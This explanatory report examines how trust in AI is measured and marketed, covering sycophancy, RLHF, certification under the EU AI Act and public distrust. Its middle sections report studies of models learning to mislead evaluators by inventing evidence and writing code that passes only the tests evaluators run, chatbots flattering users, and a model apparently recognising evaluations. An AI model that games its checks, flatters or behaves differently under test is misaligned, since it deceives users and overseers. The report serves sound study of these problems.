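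The same people would have received a different label if the chatbot's starting score had been lower. The top row of the table uses the study's figures, and the other two rows are hypothetical.

| Chatbot's starting score | Average trust minus chatbot's score | Label at a threshold of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.925 | −0.267 | Undertrust |
| 0.65 | +0.008 | Well calibrated |
| 0.50 | +0.158 | Overtrust |

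The timing of the updates could also make people seem to overtrust the chatbot. When the researchers planted a mistake, the system lowered the chatbot's score before the participant saw the faulty answer, but updated the measure of her trust only after she rated the answer. In one session, a planted mistake raised the measured excess of trust from 0.146 to 0.384 before the participant could have reacted. At the next step her trust fell, and the excess dropped to 0.158.

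The choice of threshold also affected how often the system would have flagged people's trust as too high or too low, from 79% of the steps at a threshold of 0.06 to 49% at 0.15 and only 9% at 0.30. The researchers set the strictest threshold for legal tasks, which they considered the riskiest, yet the system flagged those tasks least often because the differences between the scores happened to be smaller there. They conclude that a system like theirs should start from evidence about the actual task, or apply no label until it has enough evidence.

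A standard warning to verify the chatbot's output left people's trust scores unchanged at 21 of the 26 steps where it was the only response to apparent overtrust. Correcting the chatbot's answers reduced the measured excess of trust all six times the researchers tried it, but it did so by raising the chatbot's trustworthiness score, not by making people more cautious. People's trust also rose in three of the six cases.

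Other researchers do not measure trustworthiness. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* measured calibration by asking people to judge whether their trust matched the system's performance. But people who trust a poor system too much presumably believe it deserves their trust, so they could score well on this measure.

### Whether trust is the right thing to calibrate

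People can sometimes adjust their behavior to a system's reliability without reporting a matching change in trust. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), participants identified colors with the help of an automated aid. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% during the task for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants' dependence on the aid followed its reliability, but the two groups did not differ in how much they trusted it. Measuring trust alone would have suggested that participants had not noticed the change.

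A remedy may change the trust people report without improving their decisions, or vice versa. Researchers testing a remedy meant to improve decisions therefore need to measure those decisions directly, even if the policy behind it refers only to trust.

In October 2026, Benk and Sokol objected more broadly to the focus on calibrating trust. They argue that relying on an AI is a form of delegation, which is only one of several ways to handle an uncertain decision. People can also follow a rule, keep to a routine or take small steps. An experiment in which people can only accept or reject an AI's answer leaves out these alternatives.

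For example, a doctor who is unsure about an X-ray can splint the wrist and examine it again a week later. This may be the best choice whether or not the software is right about the fracture. An experiment in which she could say only whether the bone was broken would leave out this option, and so would software that gave her only a yes or no.

Benk and Sokol would like AI to help people with these earlier parts of a decision, such as working out their goals, their options and how to choose between them. They admit that such help would be hard to evaluate, because people tend to judge decisions by their results. In their example, few people would call a hiker's choice of path successful after she injured her head, even if she had chosen it sensibly.

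Their objection does not undermine experiments on tasks with clear answers, such as reading X-rays for fractures, but it limits how far the results apply to tasks such as hiring, where a manager could also interview more people, offer a trial period or leave the job unfilled. Given this objection, the hospital could improve its test by counting how often its doctors order a second scan, as well as how often they overrule the software when it is wrong.

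## How a goal of raising trust can reward appearances

A company can raise customers' trust in its product by making the product better or by making it look better, and a goal of raising trust rewards both equally.

### A model of the incentive

A simple mathematical model, with invented numbers, illustrates when spending on appearances is worthwhile. A company can buy units of real reliability, such as fewer missed fractures, or units of reassuring presentation, such as a friendly voice or an attractive screen. Each unit of reliability costs c and raises the product's perceived trustworthiness by a. Each unit of presentation costs d and raises perceived trustworthiness by b.

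A unit of money spent on reliability therefore raises perceived trustworthiness by a/c, while a unit spent on presentation raises it by b/d. If customers or officials reward only perceived trustworthiness, the company does best to spend on presentation whenever b/d exceeds a/c.

Suppose a unit of reliability costs 10 (c = 10) and adds only 0.3 points of trust (a = 0.3), because customers rarely see the product's mistakes. A unit of presentation costs 2 (d = 2) and adds 0.5 points (b = 0.5). With 100 to spend, the company could buy 10 units of reliability and gain 3 points of trust, or buy 50 units of presentation and gain 25 points, about eight times as much. Spending the money on presentation would leave the product as unreliable as before.

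A government agency faces the same choice if its minister judges it by surveys of public trust. Advertising existing AI laws might raise the survey figures faster than hiring inspectors to enforce them.

Four things can change these terms. Independent tests let customers see how reliable a product is, which raises a, and give them less reason to judge by presentation, which lowers b. A duty to disclose unfavorable results makes it harder for a company to present a flattering picture, which raises d. Liability for injuries makes each improvement in reliability save the company money, which lowers the net cost c. Repeat use has the same effects as testing if users find out when the product was wrong. The table gives an invented example of each.

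| | a | c | b | d | Trust per unit of money spent on reliability | Trust per unit of money spent on presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0.3 | 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Independent tests | 0.9 | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Disclosure | 0.3 | 10 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Tests and disclosure | 0.9 | 10 | 0.2 | 8 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Liability | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
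| Repeat use with visible results | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

In this example, tests and disclosure make reliability the cheaper way for the company to gain trust only when they are combined. Liability is enough alone only because it is heavy. Each unit of reliability has to save the company more than 8.8 in expected damages for reliability to become the cheaper option, so a saving of 5 would not be enough.

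Liao and Sundar recommend raising d across a whole industry. They borrow the idea of costly signaling from evolutionary psychology, where a signal stays honest if animals without the quality it advertises cannot send it. They suggest that developers rely on "expensive" cues, such as thorough documentation or a good record in audits, but worry that small companies may not be able to afford them. However, expense keeps a signal honest only if the signal costs more for a company whose product is bad. A rich company with a poor product can afford a beautiful interface, as in the example Jacovi and colleagues used.

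A goal of raising trust can also be harmless in the model. If a/c exceeds b/d, the company pursues the goal by improving its product. If people underrate a product that is already good, reassuring presentation can correct their mistake. If a regulator enforces a high standard before products go on sale, companies cannot cut reliability below that standard to improve presentation, although people may still trust some products more than they should.

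In practice, additional spending on either presentation or reliability would probably raise trust by less and less, so most companies would spend on both. Companies also have other reasons to make good products. The incentive shifts spending toward presentation but doesn't fully determine it.

### Warmth and human likeness

One experiment gives some idea of how much a chatbot's competence and warmth each affect trust. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 58 people talk to a chatbot instructed to show low, medium or high warmth and competence. Going from the least to the most competent version raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while going from the coldest to the warmest raised it by 0.6.

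So people cared about four times as much about competence. But presentation would still be the better purchase for a company if it cost less than a quarter as much, and a developer can make a chatbot warmer by adding a few lines of instructions. Most of the gain from competence also came between the low and medium levels. Going from medium to high added only 0.3 points, so a company with a decent chatbot might gain little trust by improving it further. (The researchers varied competence through instructions too, so some of its effect may come from the chatbot merely sounding capable.)

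Human likeness seems to raise trust less than many critics fear. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,400 people in six countries. The most humanlike version of the chatbot had a human name and emoji, paused before answering, wrote informally and expressed warmth. The least humanlike had a robot emoji and kept to the facts. Participants then played a game with real stakes, deciding how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. Those who used the most humanlike version entrusted almost the same amount as those who used the least humanlike, and the study was large enough to rule out all but a small difference.

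The averages may hide differences between countries. Humanlike design increased reported trust among Brazilian participants, but one humanlike version lowered it among Japanese participants. These results are tentative because about 100 people tested each version in each country. The conversations were also short and covered subjects such as food, so they provide little evidence about people who confide in a chatbot for months.

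Companies may have another reason to make chatbots humanlike, even if doing so does not raise trust. People sent more messages to the most humanlike chatbot than to the least humanlike one. In the researchers' first study, 76% of participants wanted an AI system even more humanlike than the one they had just used. A company that measured success by how much people used its chatbot would favor the humanlike design.

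Masotti explains in *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents* why emotional cues could mislead people. A stranded driver has good reason to prefer a stranger who seems concerned over one who seems indifferent, because people who show compassion usually feel it and act on it. But a chatbot can produce compassionate words whether or not it will help. Similarly, a friend who expresses guilt is more likely to behave better next time, but a chatbot's apology is no evidence that it won't repeat the mistake.

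The argument is right about the cues' value as evidence, but it may overstate how easily people are fooled. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, a second group of 57 people talked to a chatbot that varied in empathy. They trusted it about half a point more when it showed that it understood their feelings, but no more when it seemed to share them.

### When reassurance makes a system worse

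Presentation can also reduce reliability, although the model assumes it has no effect. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the answers in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content. They then trained five language models on the rewritten answers and tested the models on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories.

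The warm models gave wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than the originals, which had error rates of 4% to 35%. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to about 12 when the user expressed sadness. Training two of the models to sound cold did little harm to their accuracy and sometimes improved it, so the warmth seems to have caused the extra errors, not the additional training.

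On two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, however, nearly all the warm models did about as well as the originals, so a customer who compared only those scores would not have known of any change.

Suppose that each unit of presentation in the model also destroys half a unit of reliability. Perceived trustworthiness then rises by 0.5 for the presentation and falls by 0.15 for the lost reliability, a net gain of 0.35 for a cost of 2. Money spent on presentation still raises trust nearly six times as much as the same amount spent on reliability. A company that followed this incentive would increase its customers' trust while making its product worse.

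### Confident wording

Writers can also make an answer more convincing by removing words such as "perhaps" and "might". *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), an experiment on AI explanations, treats it as well established by earlier research that a confident tone increases trust even in wrong answers and a hedged tone lowers it. Confident wording takes almost no effort, so b/d is high.

A confident tone would be a useful signal if AI systems used it only when they were likely to be right, but *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training discourages this. When human raters compare a careful, accurate answer with a confident one that is slightly wrong, they often choose the confident one because it seems more complete. Developers then train the model to produce more answers like the ones raters chose. The paper relies on other people's data for this argument. Raters are also sometimes right to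 prefer the more complete answer, since a hedge can be a way to avoid the question.

Some ways of explaining an AI's answer make mistakes easier to notice. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several of them with people who did not know how to solve a problem themselves. People who saw arguments both for and against the answer performed about as well as those who saw a summary of the AI's reasoning, but were less likely to accept wrong answers. In the model's terms, showing both sides raises a. A developer who wants only to raise trust has little reason to choose this over the summary, because it also gives people grounds for doubt.

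### Training on approval

A company can end up favoring appearances in its products without anyone deciding to. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the first model to score well on the predictions. Although the developer wants correct answers, this training rewards answers that look correct to the raters, whether or not they are.

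Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what this does to people's judgment. In one task, a model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answers. 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge whether each answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote short programs, and 10 students had ten minutes to check each one. The researchers paid evaluators more for judging correctly.

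After the training, evaluators approved the model's answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the answers were barely more correct. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |

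On the programming task, the same figure rose by 18 points. In a pilot study, evaluators typically tried about two simple tests on each program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. The model learned to write programs that passed the tests evaluators thought of but failed others, and its programs became harder to read. When answering questions, it learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers.

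These models were small even by 2024 standards, and the evaluators had little time, so the study is weak evidence about how often today's systems mislead people. It does show that ordinary training can raise approval by making mistakes harder to find, without anyone intending it.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, endorse their doubts and encourage their anger. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

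The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The warning signs were weaker. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery. The company relied on the favorable results and launched the update, then began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. It has since promised to block releases over such concerns even when user tests look good.

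Later research found flattery in many other systems. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The researchers also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering one were about 25% more convinced they were in the right and 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

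In a related experiment, neither telling people that the advice came from an AI instead of a person nor giving it a neutral, machine-like style reduced its effect on their judgment. Labels and less humanlike design may therefore do little to reduce the effect of flattery, because people respond to the agreement itself.

Flattery has limits as a way to gain trust. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) asked people to judge responses ranging from critical to extremely flattering. Their opinions improved as the responses went from critical to mildly supportive, then declined as the flattery increased. In the model, this means that b shrinks and eventually turns negative as a company spends more on presentation.

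Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found something similar with GPT-5.4-mini. They tested it with instructions to be objective, mildly flattering or very flattering, and with no such instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged it, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the very flattering version 8.7%. They then had about 400 people use the four versions to discuss politics or improve an email.

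People rated the objective version as less trustworthy than the default, and as less respectful and satisfying than all the others. But the flattering versions scored no higher than the default, perhaps because the default already flattered people as much as they liked. The quality of people's emails did not differ significantly between the versions, so flattery did no measurable harm on these tasks. Participants also had no direct way to see how the versions differed in accuracy. A company that chose between the objective and default versions by user trust would have picked the default, which gave in to users more easily.

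### Publishing the best result

A company can also make a product look good by choosing which results to publish. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers, and its rankings became important advertising for developers. Researchers led by Shivalika Singh reported in 2025 that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the study.

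Reporting only the best of many results overstates performance, even if every result is honest. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a product, and chance typically moves each score 10 points up or down. On average, the best score will be about 20 points above the versions' true level. A reader who sees only that score will overrate the product.

In that case, Meta did more than pick a lucky result. It publicly entered an experimental version that it had tuned for conversation, which was not the version people could download. Wen and colleagues also used votes of this kind for one of their rewards, so a model can climb such a ranking by becoming more persuasive. Requiring developers to publish every result would remove the gain from choosing among them, but not the gain from pleasing voters.

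### Ethics washing

Companies can also use ethical principles for appearances. Ethics washing means advertising ethical commitments instead of keeping them, often to avoid regulation. A company can publish a list of principles in a few weeks, but keeping them may mean delaying products or giving up sales. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024), a review of 329 papers, lists ethics washing and marketing among the topics in research on building trust, alongside accuracy and the removal of bias.

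In a 2019 newspaper article, Thomas Metzinger described how this could happen inside a public body. He was one of very few ethicists among the 52 members of the EU's expert group, many of whom came from industry. He wrote that the group had asked him to help draft "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. His proposed red lines included lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. Other members objected to the term and to calling anything non-negotiable, and the published guidelines listed only "critical concerns".

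Metzinger concluded that industry cultivates ethical debates to distract the public and delay effective regulation. This is one participant's account, and a committee of 52 people would probably have softened his draft even if nobody had wanted to delay a law. He also considered the guidelines the best available in the world.

The AI Act later banned some forms of social scoring, so the guidelines did not prevent regulation of one of the uses he wanted to forbid. But the Act does not apply to AI used only for military purposes, so it does not restrict autonomous weapons.

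An outsider can rarely tell from a list of principles whether a company means to keep them. A useful test is whether someone could show that the company had broken one. That would be almost impossible with "We value fairness" but easy with "we will publish our error rates for men and women before each release." A goal of raising trust gives companies no reason to prefer commitments that can be checked, unless the public has learned to disregard vague ones.

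### False claims and the law

Governments can act against companies that misrepresent their AI. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false or misleading claims about their use of AI. That September, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000, which the attorney general considered probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures.

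In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised that it was right 98% of the time. According to the FTC, independent testing on general text found that the tool was right only 53% of the time, little better than chance. The FTC's order forbids the company to make such claims without evidence but does not impose a fine.

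Penalties like these raise the cost of false presentation only slightly. If a false claim earns a company $1 million and the authorities catch one in 20, a fine must exceed $20 million to make lying unprofitable on average. Bad publicity adds to the company's losses, but probably not that much if few people have heard of the company.

Enforcement also depends on who runs the agencies. In December 2025, the FTC canceled an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, partly because it now believed the order burdened AI innovation. At the start of 2026, American companies still had reason to avoid specific false claims about accuracy, but there was less risk of enforcement against companies whose tools help others mislead people.

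The OpenAI case differs from all of these. Workado made a statement that a test could contradict, whereas OpenAI selected an update because its figures looked good, and a chatbot's friendly tone is not a claim that a court can find false. Laws against deception therefore do little about selection by metrics, even when authorities need not prove intent to mislead, as in US consumer law.

The two problems need different remedies. Fines and liability can deter someone who knows that a claim is false. A company that misleads people by accident needs a better way to measure success, for example by tracking how many wrong answers its users accept as well as how much they like the product. But a company that learns its ratings reward flattery and keeps using them in the same way can no longer call the result an accident.

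### When reputation punishes false signals

Defenders of markets can reply that no law is necessary, because customers abandon products that disappoint them and competitors expose exaggerated claims. The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users supports this argument. Users quickly noticed the change, which somewhat damaged the company's reputation, and the company reversed it within days.

Reputation worked in that case because the flattery was obvious. People will tend to punish the maker of a product that only looks good if they use the product often, soon learn whether it was right, and can switch to a rival. Someone who relies on a navigation app will notice if it keeps sending her down closed roads.

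The mistakes that Wen and colleagues studied are different because the training made them harder to notice. Many mistakes in medicine are also hard to notice. Suppose two hospitals each see 1,000 patients with fractures in a year, and one uses software that misses 50 fractures while the other's misses 20. If each hospital learns of only one missed fracture in ten, the first will hear of about 5 and the second about 2. With numbers this small, the worse software would look at least as good as the better one in about one year out of six. A hospital might need several years of records to be confident that it had bought the worse product, and by then the developer would probably have updated it.

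Competition can also strengthen the incentive to mislead. If users trust an objective chatbot less than one that gives in to them, as Naveed and Fain found, a company offering the objective one may lose customers to its rivals. Manzini and colleagues argue that people who trust an AI assistant need evidence about its developer's incentives as well as its competence. A developer that earns more when people return more often may not want its assistant to tell them they are wrong.

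Competitors expose a false signal only if they can prove that their own product is better. A company with more accurate fracture software would gain from a public comparison on the same X-rays, but it cannot run one if its rival's contracts forbid customers to publish test results. Where an independent party makes such comparisons and hospitals read them, reputation can do much of what its defenders expect. Otherwise, a product can keep a good reputation as long as its mistakes are spread among patients who don't know about one another.

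## Audits, certificates and public distrust

A hospital might discover over several years that its fracture software misses too many broken bones, but a patient with a sore wrist has no way to test the software and may not know that the hospital uses it. Her trust in it is sensible only if someone competent has examined it and would have stopped the hospital from using it if it were bad.

### Trust in rules and regulators

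Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, base a theory of public trust on this dependence. They object that most researchers who study trust in AI assume a user who chooses a particular system and can watch how it performs. Members of the public mostly come across AI in other products and in decisions other people make, often without noticing. They can't switch to a different system, so their distrust puts little pressure on companies to improve.

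Knowles and Richards argue that the object of public trust or distrust is the whole arrangement of rules, auditors and penalties that governs AI. Drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, they say such an arrangement needs recognizable signs, norms that people see enforced, and officials with the power to enforce them. A white coat is one such sign, and a patient trusts the stranger wearing it because she assumes that medical schools and licensing boards keep frauds out. In 2021, Knowles and Richards found all three elements underdeveloped for AI. Companies and governments had published many principles, but few people had seen anyone punished for breaking them. On this account, people distrust AI because nobody guarantees that it is safe, and teaching them how it works would not help much.

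They therefore recommend that developers write their documentation for expert auditors. They doubt that ordinary people could use a label for AI like the ones on food. They also suggest that explaining to the public how a system works may reduce trust, because it implies that people have to judge each system for themselves. They want authorities to announce when they find and remove harmful AI, and to build up a body of decisions, like case law, about which systems deserve trust.

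Knowles and Richards did not test this theory, but it fits the Melbourne survey's finding that people who believed in existing safeguards trusted AI more. Such a belief can be mistaken. Knowles and Richards insist that a certificate must rest on a genuine audit, but most people can't tell a genuine audit from a superficial one. Knowles and Richards also advise balancing news of harmful AI with stories of AI doing good, which could raise trust whether or not the stories gave a fair picture.

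### From the test to the auditor

A certificate can give the patient a good reason to trust the software only if someone has tested the software and an auditor has judged the results. The test may measure the wrong thing. Knowles and Richards point out that a sound AI component does not guarantee a sound system, and that people can sometimes make up for a flawed component. A test on stored X-rays measures the software alone, but what matters to the patient is how many fractures go untreated when busy doctors rely on it.

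Tests of general-purpose models have a further weakness, because some models can recognize them. OpenAI reported in its safety report (system card) for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026, that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. Volkswagen's diesel cars misled regulators in a similar way. Their software recognized official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only then, so cars that passed the test polluted far more on the road. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this deliberately, whereas a model might learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. A model that recognizes a test may still behave the same way elsewhere, but an auditor can no longer assume so and needs evidence from real use, which is scarce before a product goes on sale.

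Auditors can also fail to obtain good evidence. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone, although an approved German assessment body had certified its quality system. The assessors visited the factory eight times in ten years and announced every visit in advance. They never inspected the company's business records or ordered a test of the implants. The implants carried the CE mark, which the AI Act also uses.

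### Who assesses a system under the AI Act

The AI Act requires a high-risk system to undergo a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the legal requirements, before it goes on sale. Under the amended law, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the type of system determines who does the check.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
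|---|---|
| AI for hiring, grading exams, credit scoring, public benefits, critical infrastructure, border control or the courts, and most AI for policing | The provider |
| Biometric AI, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied the official European standards or specifications; otherwise an outside body |
| AI in products covered by other safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often an outside body |

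A national authority approves and monitors the outside body, which is called a *notified body*. The body must be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors, and it may not do consulting work that would compromise its judgment. However, the provider can usually choose among notified bodies, so one with a reputation for strictness may lose customers. A public authority acts as the notified body for biometric systems meant for the police, immigration authorities or EU institutions.

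Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the procedure for self-assessment. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the law and examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements. An employer that buys hiring software therefore relies on the seller's assessment of its own documentation.

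One reason for this choice is that developers know their systems best. Another is that Europe does not yet have many qualified AI auditors. The provider must also sign a declaration that makes it responsible for compliance, and must keep that declaration available to the authorities for ten years. The European Commission can later extend outside assessment to hiring software and the other systems in the table's first row, but it must first consider how well self-assessment has worked. That may be difficult to judge, because the most important failures would be those that providers overlooked or did not report.

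Providers of biometric systems must use an outside body for assessment when they have no technical standards or official specifications to follow. More will be able to assess themselves as standards arrive, so the delay in publishing standards prolongs outside assessment. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026, reports that the first standard for high-risk AI came out that month, 18 months after the original deadline. It covers quality management in companies that provide AI. A company can have orderly procedures and still make inaccurate software, as the implant case shows for another kind of product.

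Some safety laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow official standards. In the 2026 amendment, the European Union also confirmed that adding high-risk AI to such a product does not by itself mean the manufacturer must use an outside assessor, as long as it also applies standards or specifications covering all the AI requirements.

None of these assessments will be compulsory until the postponed requirements take effect in December 2027 and August 2028. Even then, the exemption for systems already on the market is broad. The European Union explains that if a company has lawfully sold a single unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without further certification, as long as the design stays the same. So in 2030, a hospital could buy a new copy of fracture software that nobody has assessed under the AI Act.

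### What people can learn from the CE mark

A company puts the letters CE on a product to declare that it meets the EU's requirements. The mark already appears on toys, phones and medical devices. For high-risk AI, it can be digital if users can easily find it. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number must follow the letters, so a mark without a number means that no notified body was responsible. Most people have probably never noticed these numbers.

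Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 AI systems fall short of the legal requirements. If outside assessors catch 90% of these, 20 bad systems will get the mark along with the 800 good ones, so about 2% of the marked systems will be bad. If companies assess their own systems and catch only 20%, 160 bad systems will get the mark, and about 17% of the marked systems will be bad. If half of all marked systems were assessed each way, someone who saw only the mark would expect about 10% to be bad. She would trust the independently assessed systems too little and the self-assessed ones too much. These catch rates are invented, but the problem arises whenever outside assessors find more faults than companies do.

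The CE mark can also mean different things on similar products. Two X-ray programs might both carry it as medical devices, although only the newer one has had to meet the AI Act's requirements. The formal declaration behind the mark lists the laws it covers, but a patient is unlikely to read that declaration.

Many people affected by a system will not see the mark, such as job applicants, who never open the recruiter's software. Under the Act, the employer must tell an applicant that it is using high-risk AI to help decide about her, and she can then look the system up in a public EU database. But entries on AI for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go in a section that only the authorities can see. This secrecy may protect investigations, but it means that asylum seekers, who can hardly avoid such systems, cannot check them.

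The European Commission's *AI Act*, a web page for the public, says the law "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer." For hiring software, this trust will rest mainly on the seller's own assessment, backed by the risk of penalties if the authorities find the assessment was wrong.

Reassurance can affect people's trust even when they know little about what supports it. Laux and colleagues describe a Japanese study by Naomi Aoki about plans for nursing care. More people trusted a plan prepared with AI over one prepared without it if they were told that a human was still involved in the decision. That response is sensible if the human catches mistakes, but the experiments on automation bias show that human overseers often miss them. The message would be equally reassuring either way. None of the empirical studies that Laux and colleagues reviewed included EU citizens, so there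 was little direct evidence of how Europeans would respond to the Act's signals.

### Acceptable risk in the final law

Laux and colleagues argued that the Commission's 2021 proposal treated a system as trustworthy once experts judged its risks acceptable. The final law keeps the main elements of that approach. Article 9 requires that the risks remaining in a high-risk system be "judged to be acceptable", and the 2026 amendment did not change this wording. In most cases the provider still makes that judgment. The recitals present the conformity assessment as a way to ensure a high level of trustworthiness.

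The law does more than the proposal did to consider the people affected. Before first using a high-risk system, public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must assess how the system could affect fundamental rights. They must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific harms those groups might suffer, plan what to do if the harms occur, and report the results to an authority. People can also complain to the authorities about breaches of the Act. But the assessment need not include asking the affected groups what risks they would accept.

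This omission matters because experts and citizens may disagree about a risk even when they agree on the facts. A developer of software that detects welfare fraud might find it acceptable to flag one honest family in 100, but a family that loses its income for months while officials investigate might not. Laux and colleagues describe two ways of regulating such risks. One leaves the judgment to experts, on the ground that ordinary people often weigh costs and benefits badly. The other gives the public a say, on the ground that knowing more about a technology does not entitle experts to decide what others must put up with. The Act mostly follows the first approach.

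A law based on acceptable risk might still lead people to trust AI. Laux and colleagues cite research showing that people who trust the institutions managing a risk also tend to find the risk acceptable, but it is less clear which causes which. If trust in institutions comes first, the AI Act can reassure people only if they already trust those who apply it. If people's attitudes to the technology come first, its results will matter more than the certificate. In the Melbourne survey, most respondents did not know of any law that applied to AI, so few could have based their trust on one at the time.

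### When openness lowers trust

Letting people see how an activity is carried out may lower their trust in it, although governments often expect the opposite. Laux and colleagues report an example from O'Neill. The United Kingdom required annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories, to make research more trustworthy through transparency, but the reports seem only to have increased the public's mistrust of scientists and drug companies.

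If the government wanted to raise trust, the reports failed. If it wanted trust to match trustworthiness, the result depends on what people learned. Some may have trusted scientists only because they didn't know how many animals laboratories used. If they objected to the experiments once they knew, their loss of trust was an improvement. Others may have assumed that a large number of animals meant cruel or careless research, and so lost trust without good reason in scientists who were following strict rules. A count of animals doesn't show whether the scientists obeyed the rules, so it isn't enough to tell whether they deserved less trust.

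Reports on AI can mislead people in the same way. Suppose a hospital accurately reports that its software missed 20 of 1,000 fractures last year, but leaves out that doctors working alone would have missed 50. Patients might then demand that doctors read the X-rays alone, even though doctors would miss more fractures that way.

Public discussion of AI can have similar effects. When British officials drafted ethical guidelines for the government's use of data, they found that people who knew more about technology were sometimes more suspicious of the methods, and that raising too many hypothetical risks could lower trust. Laux and colleagues warn against concluding from this that an official who wants only to raise trust should avoid mentioning the risks, because evidence that transparency can fail to produce trust doesn't show that secrecy would produce it. Trust that depends on secrecy can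 also be lost at the first leak or scandal.

### Good reasons to distrust a certificate

So far the patient has lacked information that an expert could supply, but some people have reason to doubt the experts. Laux and colleagues discuss the philosopher Naomi Scheman, who writes of "rational distrust of the apparently trustworthy". If institutions have treated a group badly, its members may reasonably give less weight to credentials that other people accept.

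Distrust of a certified system can be reasonable even when the certificate is accurate. Suppose a certificate correctly reports that medical software is right in 97% of cases. The software might be right 98% of the time for nine-tenths of patients and only 88% of the time for the rest. A patient in the smaller group would be wrong to apply the overall figure to herself. She may not know her group's figure, but if doctors have often overlooked illness in people like her, she has some evidence that the software, which was trained on those doctors' decisions, may do so too.

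Knowles and Richards's faith in expert auditors is open to this objection. Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues, including Richards, later developed it in *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance* (2023). They warn that supposedly objective measures of trustworthiness can reflect the outlook of privileged people and ignore marginalized people's reasons for distrust. They argue that institutions use AI to sort some people into a digital underclass and treat them as undeserving. When AI contributes to such treatment, they consider distrust of it warranted and healthy.

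More accurate software would not necessarily answer this criticism. Laux and colleagues mention a Dutch program that used an algorithm to predict welfare fraud in marginalized neighborhoods. Even if every prediction had been correct, people there could have asked why the government was not looking as hard for fraud in richer areas. An auditor who measured only the error rate would have missed this complaint. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) adds that good design should not be enough to win over people with such a complaint, and that they may need to express their distrust before they can build meaningful trust.

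Distrust also does harm, especially when it extends to every system. Suppose doctors working without the software would be right about patients in the smaller group only 80% of the time. A patient in that group who refused the software because she rightly doubted the 97% figure would get 80% accuracy instead of 88%. She would have been better off with the software, even though the certificate was misleading about its accuracy for patients like her.

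Blanket distrust, like blind trust, also weakens the incentive to improve. In the model from the previous section, a company that reduces its error rate gains trust only if people respond to the change. If a group rejects all AI whatever the evidence, a company gains no more of that group's trust with an excellent product than with a bad one. Distrust puts more pressure on companies and governments when people make clear what would change their minds. A patients' group, for instance, could demand to know the software's error rate for its own members, and agree to support the software if independent doctors confirmed that it did better than current care.

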